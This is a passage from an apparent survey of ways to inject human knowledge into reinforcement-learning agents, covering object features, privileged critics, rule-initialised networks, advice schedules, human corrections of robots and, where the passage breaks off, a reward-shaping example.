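Features can be useful inputs if they are detailed enough. In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) gave agents full maps of the scene alongside the ordinary image. One map labelled every pixel with a category such as road, car or pedestrian, another showed the distance to every point, and others showed movement and surface colour. In Doom, the agents with these maps killed over 20% more enemies. In the driving game Grand Theft Auto V, the share of trips completed roughly doubled, both on city streets and on rough trails. The driving agents learned by copying the game's autopilot, though, so only the Doom result comes from trial-and-error learning.

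These maps show where things are, unlike a single yes-or-no label. Similarly, in Minecraft, a list of the foods in view helped less than features that also included each food's rough location and how healthy it was.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the maps mainly helped the driving agents generalize. The agents were almost perfect on the training roads with or without maps, but did better with them on new roads. Agents that had to predict the maps from the image also improved, so the benefit didn't depend on perfect information. A network with the same structure but trained without the labels needed about ten times as much data to match the one with predicted maps, which rules out a bigger network alone as the cause of the gain.

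To label the maps in Grand Theft Auto V, people had to classify the game's surface textures by hand.

### Facts that are available only in training

The enemy label in Doom is an example of privileged information, which is available during training but not when the agent is in use. Simulators have a lot of it because they must track every object's exact position to draw the picture.

Actor-critic methods have a convenient place for such facts. The critic's only job is to help train the actor, and nobody needs it afterwards. It can therefore use information that the actor will never have. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, gave the critic the full state s, meaning the positions and speeds of the robot's joints and of the block it had to handle. The actor π received only the camera image o. The critic learns by reducing the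 error

(r + γ · Q(s′, π(o′)) − Q(s, a))²

and the actor learns by changing its actions so that Q(s, π(o)) goes up. The critic doesn't have to learn to see, so its estimates become accurate much sooner, and the actor gets better corrections from it.

The agent was trained in simulation and then controlled a real robot arm, with five attempts at each of three tasks: picking up a block, pushing it forward and moving it to a target. It succeeded in all 15 attempts. When the critic also had only images, the agent failed all 15. An agent that learned by imitating an expert with access to the full state succeeded three times. Fifteen attempts is a small test, but the difference is clear.

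Pinto's team also had to vary the colours, lighting and camera position in the simulation, because without this the real arm failed every time, even with the privileged critic. They also combined the method with co-training, in which a layer of the actor predicts the full state. This sped up learning in two simple simulated tasks and made it steadier in a third.

More recently, *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) showed that the critic can use any signal that depends on the state without biasing the actor's updates. In its experiments, a few well-chosen signals worked as well as the full state or better. The method can therefore be used when the full state isn't available, and an expert can help by judging which signals matter. But the paper also proposes statistical tests for choosing the signals, which might make the expert's judgment unnecessary.

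Privileged information can only help so much, because the trained actor still has to choose its actions from what it can observe. Pinto and colleagues suggest that one reason their imitation learner did worse is that the expert may have based its choices on facts the camera didn't show.

### Pointing at what matters

Pointing at the important part of a picture is sometimes easier than defining a feature. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in a method called EXPAND. Every few episodes, a person watches a recording of the agent, marks some of its actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around whatever matters for the decision, such as the lane and the nearest cars in a driving game. An object detector and a tracker suggest the boxes, so the person mostly removes the irrelevant ones.

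The good and bad marks change the Q-values. Suppose the network gives turning left a value of 4 and turning right a value of 6. If the person marks left as good, the loss is 2, the gap between left's value and the highest value. If the person marks right as bad, training lowers the value of turning right until it is a fixed margin below that of the best alternative.

The boxes help the network learn what to ignore. The program makes several copies of the picture in which everything outside the boxes is blurred, and adds a penalty if the blurring changes the Q-values:

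L = (1/g) Σᵢ (1/|A|) Σₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(fᵢ(s), a)|

Here fᵢ(s) is one of the g blurred copies and |A| is the number of actions. If blurring the clouds changes the value of turning left from 4 to 3, the network was using the clouds, and the penalty discourages this. The good and bad marks also apply to the blurred copies, so one judgement from the person provides several training examples.

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on five tasks, and the gains over agents that learned from good and bad marks alone were mostly around a third:

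- In Pixel-Taxi, a small grid world where a taxi has to deliver the right passenger, and in Pong, EXPAND needed about 35% less experience to play almost perfectly.
- In the racing game Enduro, it took 80,000 steps to reach a score that DQN-TAMER, an earlier method, reached after 120,000.
- In Asterix, it scored considerably higher than DQN-TAMER.
- In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, it was no better than the same agent without the boxes.

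The last result may have occurred because the hard part of Montezuma's Revenge is finding a long series of correct moves, and knowing which objects matter doesn't give the agent those moves.

In these experiments, trained agents judged the actions and hand-written code drew the boxes in place of a person, so the feedback was more consistent than a person's would be. People gave feedback only in Enduro, for up to 30 minutes per run, with three runs per method. They gave 2,026 judgements when they also had to provide boxes and 2,405 when they didn't. EXPAND still learned faster, so the boxes seem to have been worth the extra time.

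How the agent used the boxes made a large difference. One alternative penalized the network when its map of important pixels didn't match the boxes, and the agent failed to learn any of the five tasks. Another trained a second network to predict the boxes and hid the rest of the picture. This helped in Pong but hurt performance in the visually more complex games, perhaps because the predictions were wrong in situations the person had never marked.

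### Replacing the picture with a list of objects

An agent can also get its input from the game's memory instead of the screen image. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, and each game stores the positions of its objects there. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, worked out what the bytes mean in more than 40 games, partly by changing them and seeing how the screen changed. Their software turns the memory into a list of objects with their type, position, size and colour.

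They then trained PPO agents that received only the positions of the moving objects in the last two frames. On eight games, these agents did as well as or better than PPO agents that learned from pixels.

However, this is a best case, because reading the memory skips the problem of recognising objects. On seven games, OCAtari's lists had an average F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, of 94%. Two learned detectors that worked from the picture scored only 77% and 31%. Objects in these games are often just a few pixels, which makes them hard for a neural network to find.

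In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the same group (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) used these lists to build SCoBots, agents whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot calculates relations between the listed objects, such as the vertical distance between the ball and the player's paddle. A small network learns to act on these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of tests that a person can follow. In a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right because the skier is more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

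An expert can also guide a SCoBot by deleting concepts that don't seem to matter. In Kangaroo and Skiing, the guided agents received extra rewards as well. The average scores after 20 million frames, with three training runs for each agent, were:

| Game | Pixels | Objects, no guidance | Objects, with guidance | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
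| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 4 |
| Freeway | 34 | 33 | 33 | 30 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

Without guidance, the agents that used objects had a higher average score than the pixel agents in seven of the nine games, though some of the differences are small. The pixel agents were also weaker than they could have been. The researchers' own pixel agents scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix with an older version of the games and clipped rewards. The table shows that agents can learn to play from objects alone about as well as from pixels in this setting, but it isn't good evidence that objects are better.

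Guidance lowered the agent's score in Boxing from 97 to 69. The concepts removed for that game included the objects' previous positions and speed. Removing them may have been a mistake, since it is useful to know which way an opponent is moving.

### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

The most useful result of the readable features was the discovery that an unguided SCoBot playing Pong largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues saw in its decision tree that it positioned its paddle by comparing it with the opponent's. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, and the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers, so the opponent's paddle is more reliable to follow.

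To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. The SCoBot's score dropped to the level of random play, and so did the scores of the pixel agents, which had apparently learned the same shortcut. The usual way of inspecting a pixel agent is to map the pixels that mattered for its decisions. These maps hadn't revealed the shortcut because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

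The researchers called the problem previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already reported signs of it. Its Pong agents beat an opponent that always tracked the ball, but did no better than random against a person or a differently programmed opponent. The paper suggested that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. With SCoBots, researchers could confirm this by reading the policy.

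Human-named features also made the shortcut easy to fix. The researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. It scored 17.5 in the normal game, about the same as before, and could now also play against an invisible opponent. The features did not prevent the shortcut, since the first SCoBot had learned it too, but they let a person notice it and remove it by deleting one item, which nobody can do with a pixel agent.

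### Missing concepts and imperfect recognisers

When features replace the picture, the list must include everything the agent needs. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, but OCAtari treats the walls as background and leaves them out. An agent given only the list is told where the ghosts are but not which way it can go. An agent that sees the picture can learn about the walls from it, whether it uses features as an extra input, as a training target or not at all.

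Assumptions built into the features can have a similar effect. Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016), in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that finds the objects in a simple game by itself and then learns only from the relations between objects that are close together. The goal is to collect crosses and avoid circles. When the objects were placed randomly, about 70% of those the agent collected were crosses, while DQN stayed at around 50%, no better than chance. But when the layout was always the same, DQN reached 100% and the new agent still got only 70%. DQN could learn one good route through the whole grid, which the new agent couldn't do because its designers had assumed that distant objects don't matter. Garnelo and colleagues accepted this loss in exchange for faster learning.

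Recognition errors are the other weak point. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents that used SCoBot features and small neural networks, hiding 5% of the objects and shifting the positions by a few pixels. Only the Kangaroo agent did noticeably worse. This is encouraging, but the errors were mild compared with those of the learned detectors in the OCAtari tests. The researchers acknowledge that performance drops when a learned detector replaces the memory reader.

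### Describing the scene to a robot arm

A feature can also be correct and still add nothing, because the agent already has the information. In the SCoBot experiments, the researchers removed the calculated relations and left only the objects' properties. The neural network version got significantly worse in only one of nine games, because it could work out distances from positions by itself. The decision trees couldn't, and they got worse in six.

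The same question applies to *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Knowledge for Robotic Manipulators* (2025), in which Güitta-López, Suriani and colleagues tried to give robots common-sense knowledge. They used a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, such as "mug, has colour, red". With a language model that gives similar words similar numbers, they turned the relevant facts into an embedding, a list of 150 or 300 numbers, and added it to the output of an A3C agent's vision layers.

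The agent controlled one of two simulated arms, the TIAGo or the IRB120, and had to reach a mug, a bottle or a cereal box at the correct angle. In half of the experiments, each object could have either of two colours. The table shows how often the best version of each agent succeeded, and in brackets how many million training steps it took to get there:

| Arm and colours | Picture only | With object types | With types and colours |
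|---|---|---|---|
| TIAGo, fixed | 60% (60) | 70% (36) | 72% (48) |
| IRB120, fixed | 80% (60) | 91% (59) | 92% (60) |
| TIAGo, varying | 63% (57) | 62% (59) | 79% (24) |
| IRB120, varying | 76% (56) | 87% (43) | 86% (24) |

With the full description, the success rate rose by 10 to 16 percentage points. When the colours varied, the agents also reached their best performance in less than half the time.

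It is doubtful that the knowledge itself caused these gains. According to the paper, the embedding stays the same throughout training. It can't tell the agent which object is on the table, or what colour it is this time. A layer of the network calculates

W · x + V · k + b

where x comes from the picture, k is the embedding, b is a constant, and W and V are weights. If k never changes, then V · k + b is just another constant, and the network already had one of those. The embedding could still affect how training goes, but it doesn't add any information about the current scene.

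Network size is another possible explanation. Güitta-López and colleagues enlarged the LSTM from 128 units to 278 to make room for the embedding, and to 428 for the full description with varying colours. The two agents with 428 units also learned fastest. Size doesn't explain everything, because the TIAGo agent with 278 units did no better than the one with 128 when the colours varied. But the paper doesn't include a larger network without the embedding for comparison, the kind of check Zhou's team made.

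The statistical tests use 30 evaluations of each trained agent, with 100 attempts per evaluation. They show that one trained agent is better than another, but not that repeating the training with the embedding would again produce a better agent. A stronger test would compare several agents trained with the real embedding to several trained with random numbers in its place, all with an LSTM of the same size.

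## Rules and advice about which action to take

An agent that can recognise an enemy still has to learn what to do about it. An expert can tell the agent, either through rules written before training ("if the ladder is on the right, go right") or through suggestions while it plays. But the expert's way of playing is rarely the best, so the agent must also be able to depart from it.

### Turning a decision tree into a network

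One option is to make the rules trainable. In *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, Silva and Gombolay (2019) ask a person for a decision tree and convert it into a neural network, called a ProLoNet (Propositional Logic Net), that starts out making roughly the same choices as the tree. PPO then trains this network like any other.

Their example is cart pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The agent receives four numbers, X: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed. Suppose the person's only rule is to move left if the cart is right of centre and to move right otherwise. The network represents the test as

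D = σ(α(w · X − c))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each input, and c is the comparator, the threshold for the test. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how sharp the test is. Only the position matters for this rule, so w is (1, 0, 0, 0). The centre is at 0, so c is 0. α is 1 at the start of training.

If X is (2, 1, 0, 3), then w · X − c is 2 and D is σ(2), or 0.88, so the agent moves left with a probability of 0.88 and right with 0.12. The paper's general description adds a softmax at the end, which would change these to 0.68 and 0.32, but its worked example leaves that out. If the cart is only 0.1 to the right of the centre, D is 0.52 and the two moves are almost equally likely. In a tree with several tests, the network multiplies the values along each path, so two tests with values of 0.9 and 0.8 give their path a weight of 0.72.

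Training can adjust every number in this formula. For example, it might raise the weight of the cart's speed from 0 to 0.5, so the agent would correct earlier when the cart is moving fast. It can also shift the threshold or change which action the rule recommends.

A tree with only a few tests may be too small to represent a good policy, even after training. The agent therefore also trains a deeper copy, which replaces each of the tree's final choices with a new random test and two new outcomes. If the new outcomes become more decisive than the old choice, the agent adopts them. Growing the tree this way raised the average cumulative reward from 49,000 to 86,000 in lunar lander, a task in which the agent lands a small spacecraft, but made almost no difference in a StarCraft II exercise.

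### What the starting rules were worth

Silva and Gombolay tested ProLoNets on cart pole, lunar lander, the StarCraft exercise in which three soldiers hunt for enemies, and the full game of StarCraft II. One of the two researchers wrote the rules. The comparison included ordinary networks with and without memory, a ProLoNet with random starting values, and two methods that had access to the same rules, LOKI and DJINN. LOKI imitates the rules first and then switches to reinforcement learning. DJINN uses the tree to lay out the network but has to learn the content of each test from scratch.

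In cart pole, the rules made little difference (449,000 with them, 401,000 from a random start). In the StarCraft exercise, the ProLoNet with rules averaged 8,900 and the one with a random start −1,300. The full game showed the largest gap:

| Built-in opponent | Games won with the rules, before training | Games won after training | Games won by all other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14.1% | 100% | 0% |
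| Easy | 10.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% | 0% |

The rules lost almost nine games in ten, but their occasional wins were useful because an agent has to win sometimes to learn which of its actions led to wins. LOKI also didn't win a single game, although it had the same rules to imitate, so it evidently failed to copy something important.

To test how much the quality of the rules matters, the researchers randomly flipped the signs of 5% to 15% of the network's starting values. In the StarCraft exercise, the average dropped from 8,900 to between 4,100 and 5,900, still far better than a random start. In lunar lander, it dropped from 86,000 to between 45,000 and 50,000, no better than the 55,000 from a random start. Flawed rules therefore still helped where random exploration fails, but not where an agent can learn without rules.

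Silva and Gombolay also asked 15 people, mostly computer science students, to write rules for two drones that have to follow two wildfires. The participants chose from menus of actions and ready-made tests, such as whether a fire is to the west. The session took about 45 minutes. The score is minus the distance between the drones and the fires, so higher is better. Before any training, the participants' rules had a median score of −23, compared with −87 for the best baseline, a randomly initialised ProLoNet. Training improved the scores to −7.9 and −52, so the participants' rules did better untrained than the baseline did after training. One participant's written summary would send a drone east when its target was to the west, which is the kind of mistake that training can correct.

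However, the menu supplied much of the solution. "If the fire is to the north, move north" nearly solves this task, and nobody had to work out how a drone would locate the fire. The other tasks have the same limitation. The StarCraft agent receives 193 numbers, mostly counts of units, and picks from 44 high-level actions such as constructing a building. Silva and Gombolay left images to future work.

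### Rules next to a pixel policy

Some parts of a game are much easier to put into rules than others. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to rescue a joey while monkeys throw coconuts. Anyone can write a rule for getting to the next ladder, but dodging a coconut depends on timing and a few pixels. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore use rules for the first job and a pixel network for the second, and mix their proposals at every step:

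π(s) = β · π_neural(x) + (1 − β) · π_logic(z)

The neural policy takes x, the last few screen images, as input. The logic policy takes z, a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. The neural policy's weight, β, lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the situation. Suppose the neural policy gives punching a probability of 0.7 and the logic policy gives it 0. The agent then punches with a probability of 0.63 if β is 0.9, and 0.07 if β is 0.1.

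One of the trained rules for Kangaroo is

0.74 right(X) :- left_of(Player, Ladder), same_floor(Player, Ladder)

This means "go right if the player is to the left of a ladder on the same floor", and 0.74 is the rule's weight. Each condition can be partly true. If "left of the ladder" has a truth value of 0.8 and "on the same floor" has 0.9, the score for going right is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.74 ≈ 0.53. The other rules score their own actions in the same way, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. PPO trains the rule weights together with the neural network.

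A second set of rules determines β, favouring the neural policy when a monkey or a coconut is close and the logic policy when nothing is around. This is more flexible than the arbiter in Bougie and Ichise's Minecraft system, whose only input was the two proposed actions. Shindo and colleagues also tried having a network learn β from the pixels, but the average return was about half as high as with the rules in both Kangaroo (92 against 186) and Seaquest (18 against 40).

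With any mixture like this, training may settle on one policy early and never use the other, which then has no chance to improve. To prevent this, the researchers add a bonus to the training objective:

R = −β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β)

The bonus is largest, about 0.69, when β is 0.5. It falls to 0.06 when β is 0.99 and to 0 when β is 1. The bonus has a coefficient of only 0.01, so the agent can still rely almost entirely on one policy in a given situation if doing so earns enough reward.

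### What the mixture gained

The table gives scores normalized so that a human player scores 100. NUDGE is an earlier agent that acts on logical rules alone. Here it used the same rules as BlendRL, so its scores show what those rules achieve without a pixel network.

| Game | BlendRL | PPO (pixels) | DQN (pixels) | NUDGE (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 474.4 | 26.1 | 98.4 | 112.1 |
| Seaquest | 94.7 | 14.8 | 61.3 | −3.6 |
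| Donkey Kong | 48.4 | 28.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to collect divers, shoot sharks and surface before its oxygen runs out. The rules alone did worse than random play. They can point the submarine towards a diver but don't cover lining up a shot. The game penalizes surfacing without divers, so PPO learned to stay down and shoot sharks until it ran out of oxygen. BlendRL did better than either because its rule-based and neural policies each covered what the other was missing.

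The researchers also deliberately left gaps in the rules, which didn't mention that the player can punch monkeys in Kangaroo, shoot enemies in Seaquest or jump over barrels in Donkey Kong. The neural policy had to learn these moves from the reward, and the scores suggest that it did. With this design, an expert's rules can be incomplete as long as the agent gets enough practice in the situations they leave out.

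The comparison with PPO is less impressive than it looks, though. The PPO scores for Kangaroo and Seaquest match those in the SCoBots study. The stronger pixel agent in that study scored more than BlendRL's 12,619 points in Kangaroo, but it played an older version of the game. BlendRL's appendix also lists changes to the games, such as repeating the first stage of Kangaroo, but it is unclear which results they apply to. The comparison with NUDGE is more informative because BlendRL and NUDGE use the same rules and most of the same training settings.

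BlendRL also relied on a list of objects from OCAtari, which reads the game's memory. When the researchers hid each object with a probability between 10% and 50%, performance dropped considerably. If the list is missing a monkey next to the player, the agent may follow the rule for the nearest ladder when it should be fighting.

GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the rules, but the researchers had given it instructions that were already close to rules, such as going right if the player is to the left of the ladder. So GPT-4o mostly translated human knowledge into logical notation.

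### Games without enemies

To test how well the agents cope with changes, Shindo and colleagues removed the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest and the barrels from Donkey Kong. They also moved the ladders in a version of Kangaroo. PPO scored 0 in all three games, even though most people would find a game easier without enemies. BlendRL averaged 187 in Kangaroo, 113 in Seaquest and 263 in Donkey Kong.

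PPO had apparently learned to earn points from the things that were now missing, and had never learned the rest of the game. BlendRL could still climb ladders and collect divers because its rules covered those actions. A rule that refers to a ladder's current position still works when the ladder is moved, whereas a network may have learned to walk to a particular part of the screen.

This is good evidence that a pixel learner can earn rewards without learning the purpose of a game, but weaker evidence that BlendRL is robust in general. Removing the enemies took away the part of the game that the neural policy handles and kept the part that the rules describe. A harder test would change something the rules depend on, such as by adding ladders that lead nowhere. The results also varied a lot, and in Seaquest the spread over ten runs was 106, nearly as large as the average.

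### Advice that fades during training

BlendRL's rules stay in the finished agent. Other designers use rules or advice only to steer what the agent tries early in training, and then withdraw them. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Embedding High-Level Knowledge into DQNs to Learn Faster and More Safely*, use a very simple schedule. Whenever a DQN agent picks an action that breaks a rule, the program replaces it with a random permitted action with probability

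P = p₀ · γᵗ

In this formula, t is the time step and γ is a decay rate, not the discount factor. If p₀ is 1 and γ is 0.999, the program always intervenes at first, but only 37% of the time after 1,000 steps and less than 1% of the time after 5,000. If no rule applies, the agent chooses the action. For safety rules, γ is 1, so the probability of intervening doesn't decay.

The schedule suits rules of thumb. In Breakout, the rule was to move the paddle towards the side the ball is on. This helps a beginner, but a good player moves to where the ball will land. The agent can learn this better strategy because the advice affects only which actions it takes, and it still learns from the reward. If following a suggestion leads to a low reward, the Q-value of that action falls, and the agent chooses something else once the suggestions stop. Gao's team report faster learning than plain DQN in Breakout,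 Flappy Bird and a shooting game.

The SymDQN experiment by Amador and Gierasimczuk shows that a rule of thumb can hurt performance when it stays in effect and also shapes the Q-values. The agent moves around a 5 by 5 grid, gaining a point for each cross it collects and losing one for each circle. One version added a rule to the training objective that an action with a higher immediate reward should also have a higher Q-value. According to the paper, the rule helped slightly at the very start. By the end of training, however, the agent earned 53% of the possible points, compared with 66% for the same agent without the rule.

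The researchers suggest a possible reason. Suppose a thin wall of circles separates the agent from a large group of crosses. The best plan is to lose a point and go through, but the rule pushes the agent to give more weight to the immediate loss than to the later gain. The same sort of knowledge did no harm when they switched it off during training and used it only to filter the finished agent's choices, and that agent earned 71%.

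### Letting the agent decide when to listen

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice* (Frazier and Riedl, 2019) ties the amount of advice to the agent's confidence, whereas a fixed schedule reduces advice whether or not the agent has learned anything. The agent works from pixels and has to find a character on the far side of a 20 by 20 Minecraft map. High walls and a hedge corridor make many places look alike, so the agent often can't tell from the picture where it is or which way to go.

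The agent estimates its confidence by comparing its Q-network's current error with the largest error so far. If the current error is comparatively small, the agent follows its own policy. Otherwise it takes the advice, if there is any. The advice therefore has less influence as the network's predictions improve, without anyone having to choose a schedule for phasing it out.

Frazier and Riedl compared two ways of using the advice. In Feedback Arbitration, each suggestion applies to one action. In Newtonian Action Advice, the agent keeps moving in the suggested direction for two more steps, much as an object keeps moving after a push. This version uses compass directions because repeating "turn left" would make the agent spin on the spot.

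Both agents learned much faster than a DQN without advice, even though the DQN was allowed 1,500 actions per episode and they had only 1,000. The agent that repeated its advice learned fastest. It moved steadily through the corridor, while the others spent much of their time near the start or along the hedges. The researchers suspect that the Feedback Arbitration agent became too confident while following a hedge and ignored advice to move away from it. The confidence measure has this weakness because it treats a small error in predicting rewards as confidence, and a stuck agent can predict quite accurately that its rewards will be poor.

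The adviser in these experiments was a program that knew the map. It gave advice either 5% or 1% of the time, and its suggestions were either always right or random half the time. More frequent and more accurate advice worked better, but even the unreliable advice was better than none.

A person's mistakes could do more damage than the "50% accurate" adviser's did. That adviser was right about 62% of the time, because half of its suggestions were random and a random choice among four directions is right about a quarter of the time. Its errors also differed from one visit to the next, so they would tend to cancel out, whereas a person who misremembers the map would give the same wrong advice at the same corner every time.

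The amount of advice is also a problem. When advice was frequent, the agents used it about 75 times per episode, or almost 19,000 times over 250 episodes. That is far more advice than most people would be willing to give.

### Reusing old advice

An agent can get by with less advice if it learns to predict what its adviser would suggest. Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a student agent that may ask only a limited number of questions of a teacher agent that has already learned the game.

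The student asks the teacher for advice when it is unsure what to do. To measure its uncertainty, a copy of its Q-network evaluates the same picture 100 times with random parts of the network switched off, and the program checks how much the outputs vary. Another network learns to imitate the teacher from the advice the student has received so far. Once the student has used up its questions, it can follow this network in situations where the network is confident. The probability that it does so in a given episode falls from 0.5 to 0.1 during training.

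The table compares this student with one that received no advice. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| Game | Teacher | No advice, first third of training | Reused advice, first third | No advice, end | Reused advice, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,556 | 197 | 359 | 1,133 | 1,105 |
| Freeway | 28.8 | 5.5 | 8.6 | 32.0 | 32.2 |
| Pong | 12 | −18.4 | −11.8 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Q*bert | 3,705 | 523 | 270 | 2,679 | 3,654 |
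| Seaquest | 8,178 | 407 | 819 | 5,748 | 8,000 |

In Pong and Seaquest, advice helped from the beginning, and the student finished at about the teacher's level. In Enduro, advice gave the student an early lead that had disappeared by the end. Freeway provides direct evidence that a student can outperform its teacher, although the agent without advice did so too.

Oddly, in Q*bert all the advised students started out worse than the one without advice, but those that reused advice finished well ahead. The paper doesn't explain this. One possible reason is that a student guided by a good teacher mostly sees the situations a good player gets into, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes until the advice becomes rarer.

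Storing and reusing advice seems to matter more than choosing when to ask for it. In Pong, a student that asked when it was unsure but never reused the answers averaged −4.1 over all of training, compared with 2.1 with reuse and −7.1 with no advice. An earlier reuse method, which chose its questions differently, did about as well as Sahir and colleagues' new one, though they had expected theirs to do better.

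### Carrying rules from small tasks to large ones

Rules can also come from an easier version of the same task. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) uses rules that earlier programs had learned in small grid worlds to guide DQN in larger ones. In DoorKey, one of these worlds, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door of the same colour and reach a goal. The rules come from a 5 by 5 grid with a single key. One rule is to pick up a key if it matches the door and the agent isn't carrying anything.

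As in ordinary DQN, the agent explores with probability ε, which falls during training. When it explores, it favors actions suggested by the rules. A suggested action gets a weight of ρ, the designer's confidence in the rules, and every other action gets 1 − ρ. The researchers set ρ to 0.8. If there are five actions and one is suggested, the agent picks that one half the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time. If none is suggested, it chooses evenly at random, as usual.

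When the agent isn't exploring, the rules still have some influence. The program multiplies each Q-value by

k = 1 + ε · w

where w is the action's weight. Suppose the network gives the suggested action a value of 0.50 and another action 0.55. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the agent chooses as follows:

| ε | Suggested action | Other action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 × 1.80 = 0.90 | 0.55 × 1.20 = 0.66 | suggested |
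| 0.3 | 0.50 × 1.24 = 0.62 | 0.55 × 1.06 = 0.58 | suggested |
| 0.05 | 0.50 × 1.04 = 0.52 | 0.55 × 1.01 = 0.56 | other |

The agent can therefore override the rules if another action looks enough better than the suggested one, and the required margin shrinks as training goes on. In DoorKey, ε never fell below 0.3, so the rules kept some influence until the end. With the weights above, another action has to look about 17% better before the agent prefers it.

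The formula works as intended only for positive values, because it multiplies them. If both actions had a value of −1, the suggested one would become −1.8 and the other −1.2 at the start of training, and the agent would avoid the suggested action. The tasks in the paper never give negative rewards, so the problem shouldn't arise there. It could arise in Frazier and Riedl's Minecraft task, where the agent loses half a point for every action.

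On an 8 by 8 grid with one key, the rules made little difference. With two or four keys, the agent that used them earned more than twice the return of plain DQN. On 16 by 16 grids with one or two keys, it was the only agent with an acceptable return. With four keys on the larger grid, every method did poorly. The rules specify which key to pick up but don't help the agent find it, which takes longer on a larger grid.

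The experiments in a second world, OfficeWorld, used rules that were partly wrong for the new tasks. In one task, the agent had to bring both coffee and mail to an office, but the rules came from a task that involved only coffee. They sent the agent to the office as soon as it had the coffee, even if it still needed the mail. In another task, the agent had to visit rooms A, B and C, but the rules covered only A and B. In both tasks, the agent with the rules still had the highest average return over five runs at the end of training.

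Veronese and colleagues found the best settings by trying several, which uses up some of the training time that the rules save. On the 8 by 8 grid with four keys, the agent did worse when the influence of the rules faded too quickly, and became unstable when ε stayed too high. It also did worse when ρ was 0.5 or less, or close to 1. They attribute the drop near 1 to trusting rules that were accurate only for the simpler task. The agent also receives a coded description of each square in view, so it doesn't have to recognise keys and doors from pixels.

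### Taking over the controls of a robot

A person can give a real robot action advice by taking over its controls. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called HIL-SERL, in which the robot first receives 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task. The robot then practises using camera images while a person watches and corrects it with a hand controller when necessary. The corrections and the robot's own attempts both become training data, and a classifier gives a reward only when the task is complete.

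Robots trained in this way learned tasks such as assembling parts of a computer and flipping an object in a pan, with near-perfect success rates on almost all the tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots that only imitated the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast. A robot that learns from a reward can improve on a person's clumsy correction instead of just copying it.

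Human corrections are often clumsy. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot during its training. They tended to step in sensibly, when the robot had stopped making progress, but their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of the corrections. The paper therefore recommends treating corrections as soft guidance. *ROVE* (2026) likewise assumes that human takeovers of humanoid robots are of mixed quality.

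This kind of advice needs no formula to phase it out, because people intervene less as the robot improves. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) describes this pattern in a system where building installers supervise the robot. But someone still has to watch the whole time, which recent systems try to avoid. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control, while a person stands by for safety. PARTS, the system in *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026), starts from a pretrained policy and needs no human corrections during practice. In its hardest task, which involves earbuds, a person still checks whether the robot has succeeded and puts the objects back when the robot can't.

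## Shaping rewards and exploration guides

An expert can point out which situations are worth reaching, rather than which actions to take, and leave the agent to work out how to get there. Reward shaping does this by giving the agent extra rewards for progress. Another approach keeps the reward unchanged and uses the expert's knowledge to decide where the agent explores next.

### The key that earns more than the door

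In the key-and-door game, suppose the door is worth 10 points and is ten steps from the key. Nothing else earns points, so a designer adds a bonus of 1 point for picking up the key. But the game lets the agent drop the key and pick it up again.

If γ is 0.99, an agent that picks up the key and walks straight to the door gets a return of

1 + 0.99¹⁰ × 10 ≈ 10.0

An agent that stays where it is, picking up the key and dropping it forever, earns the bonus on every second step:

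1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

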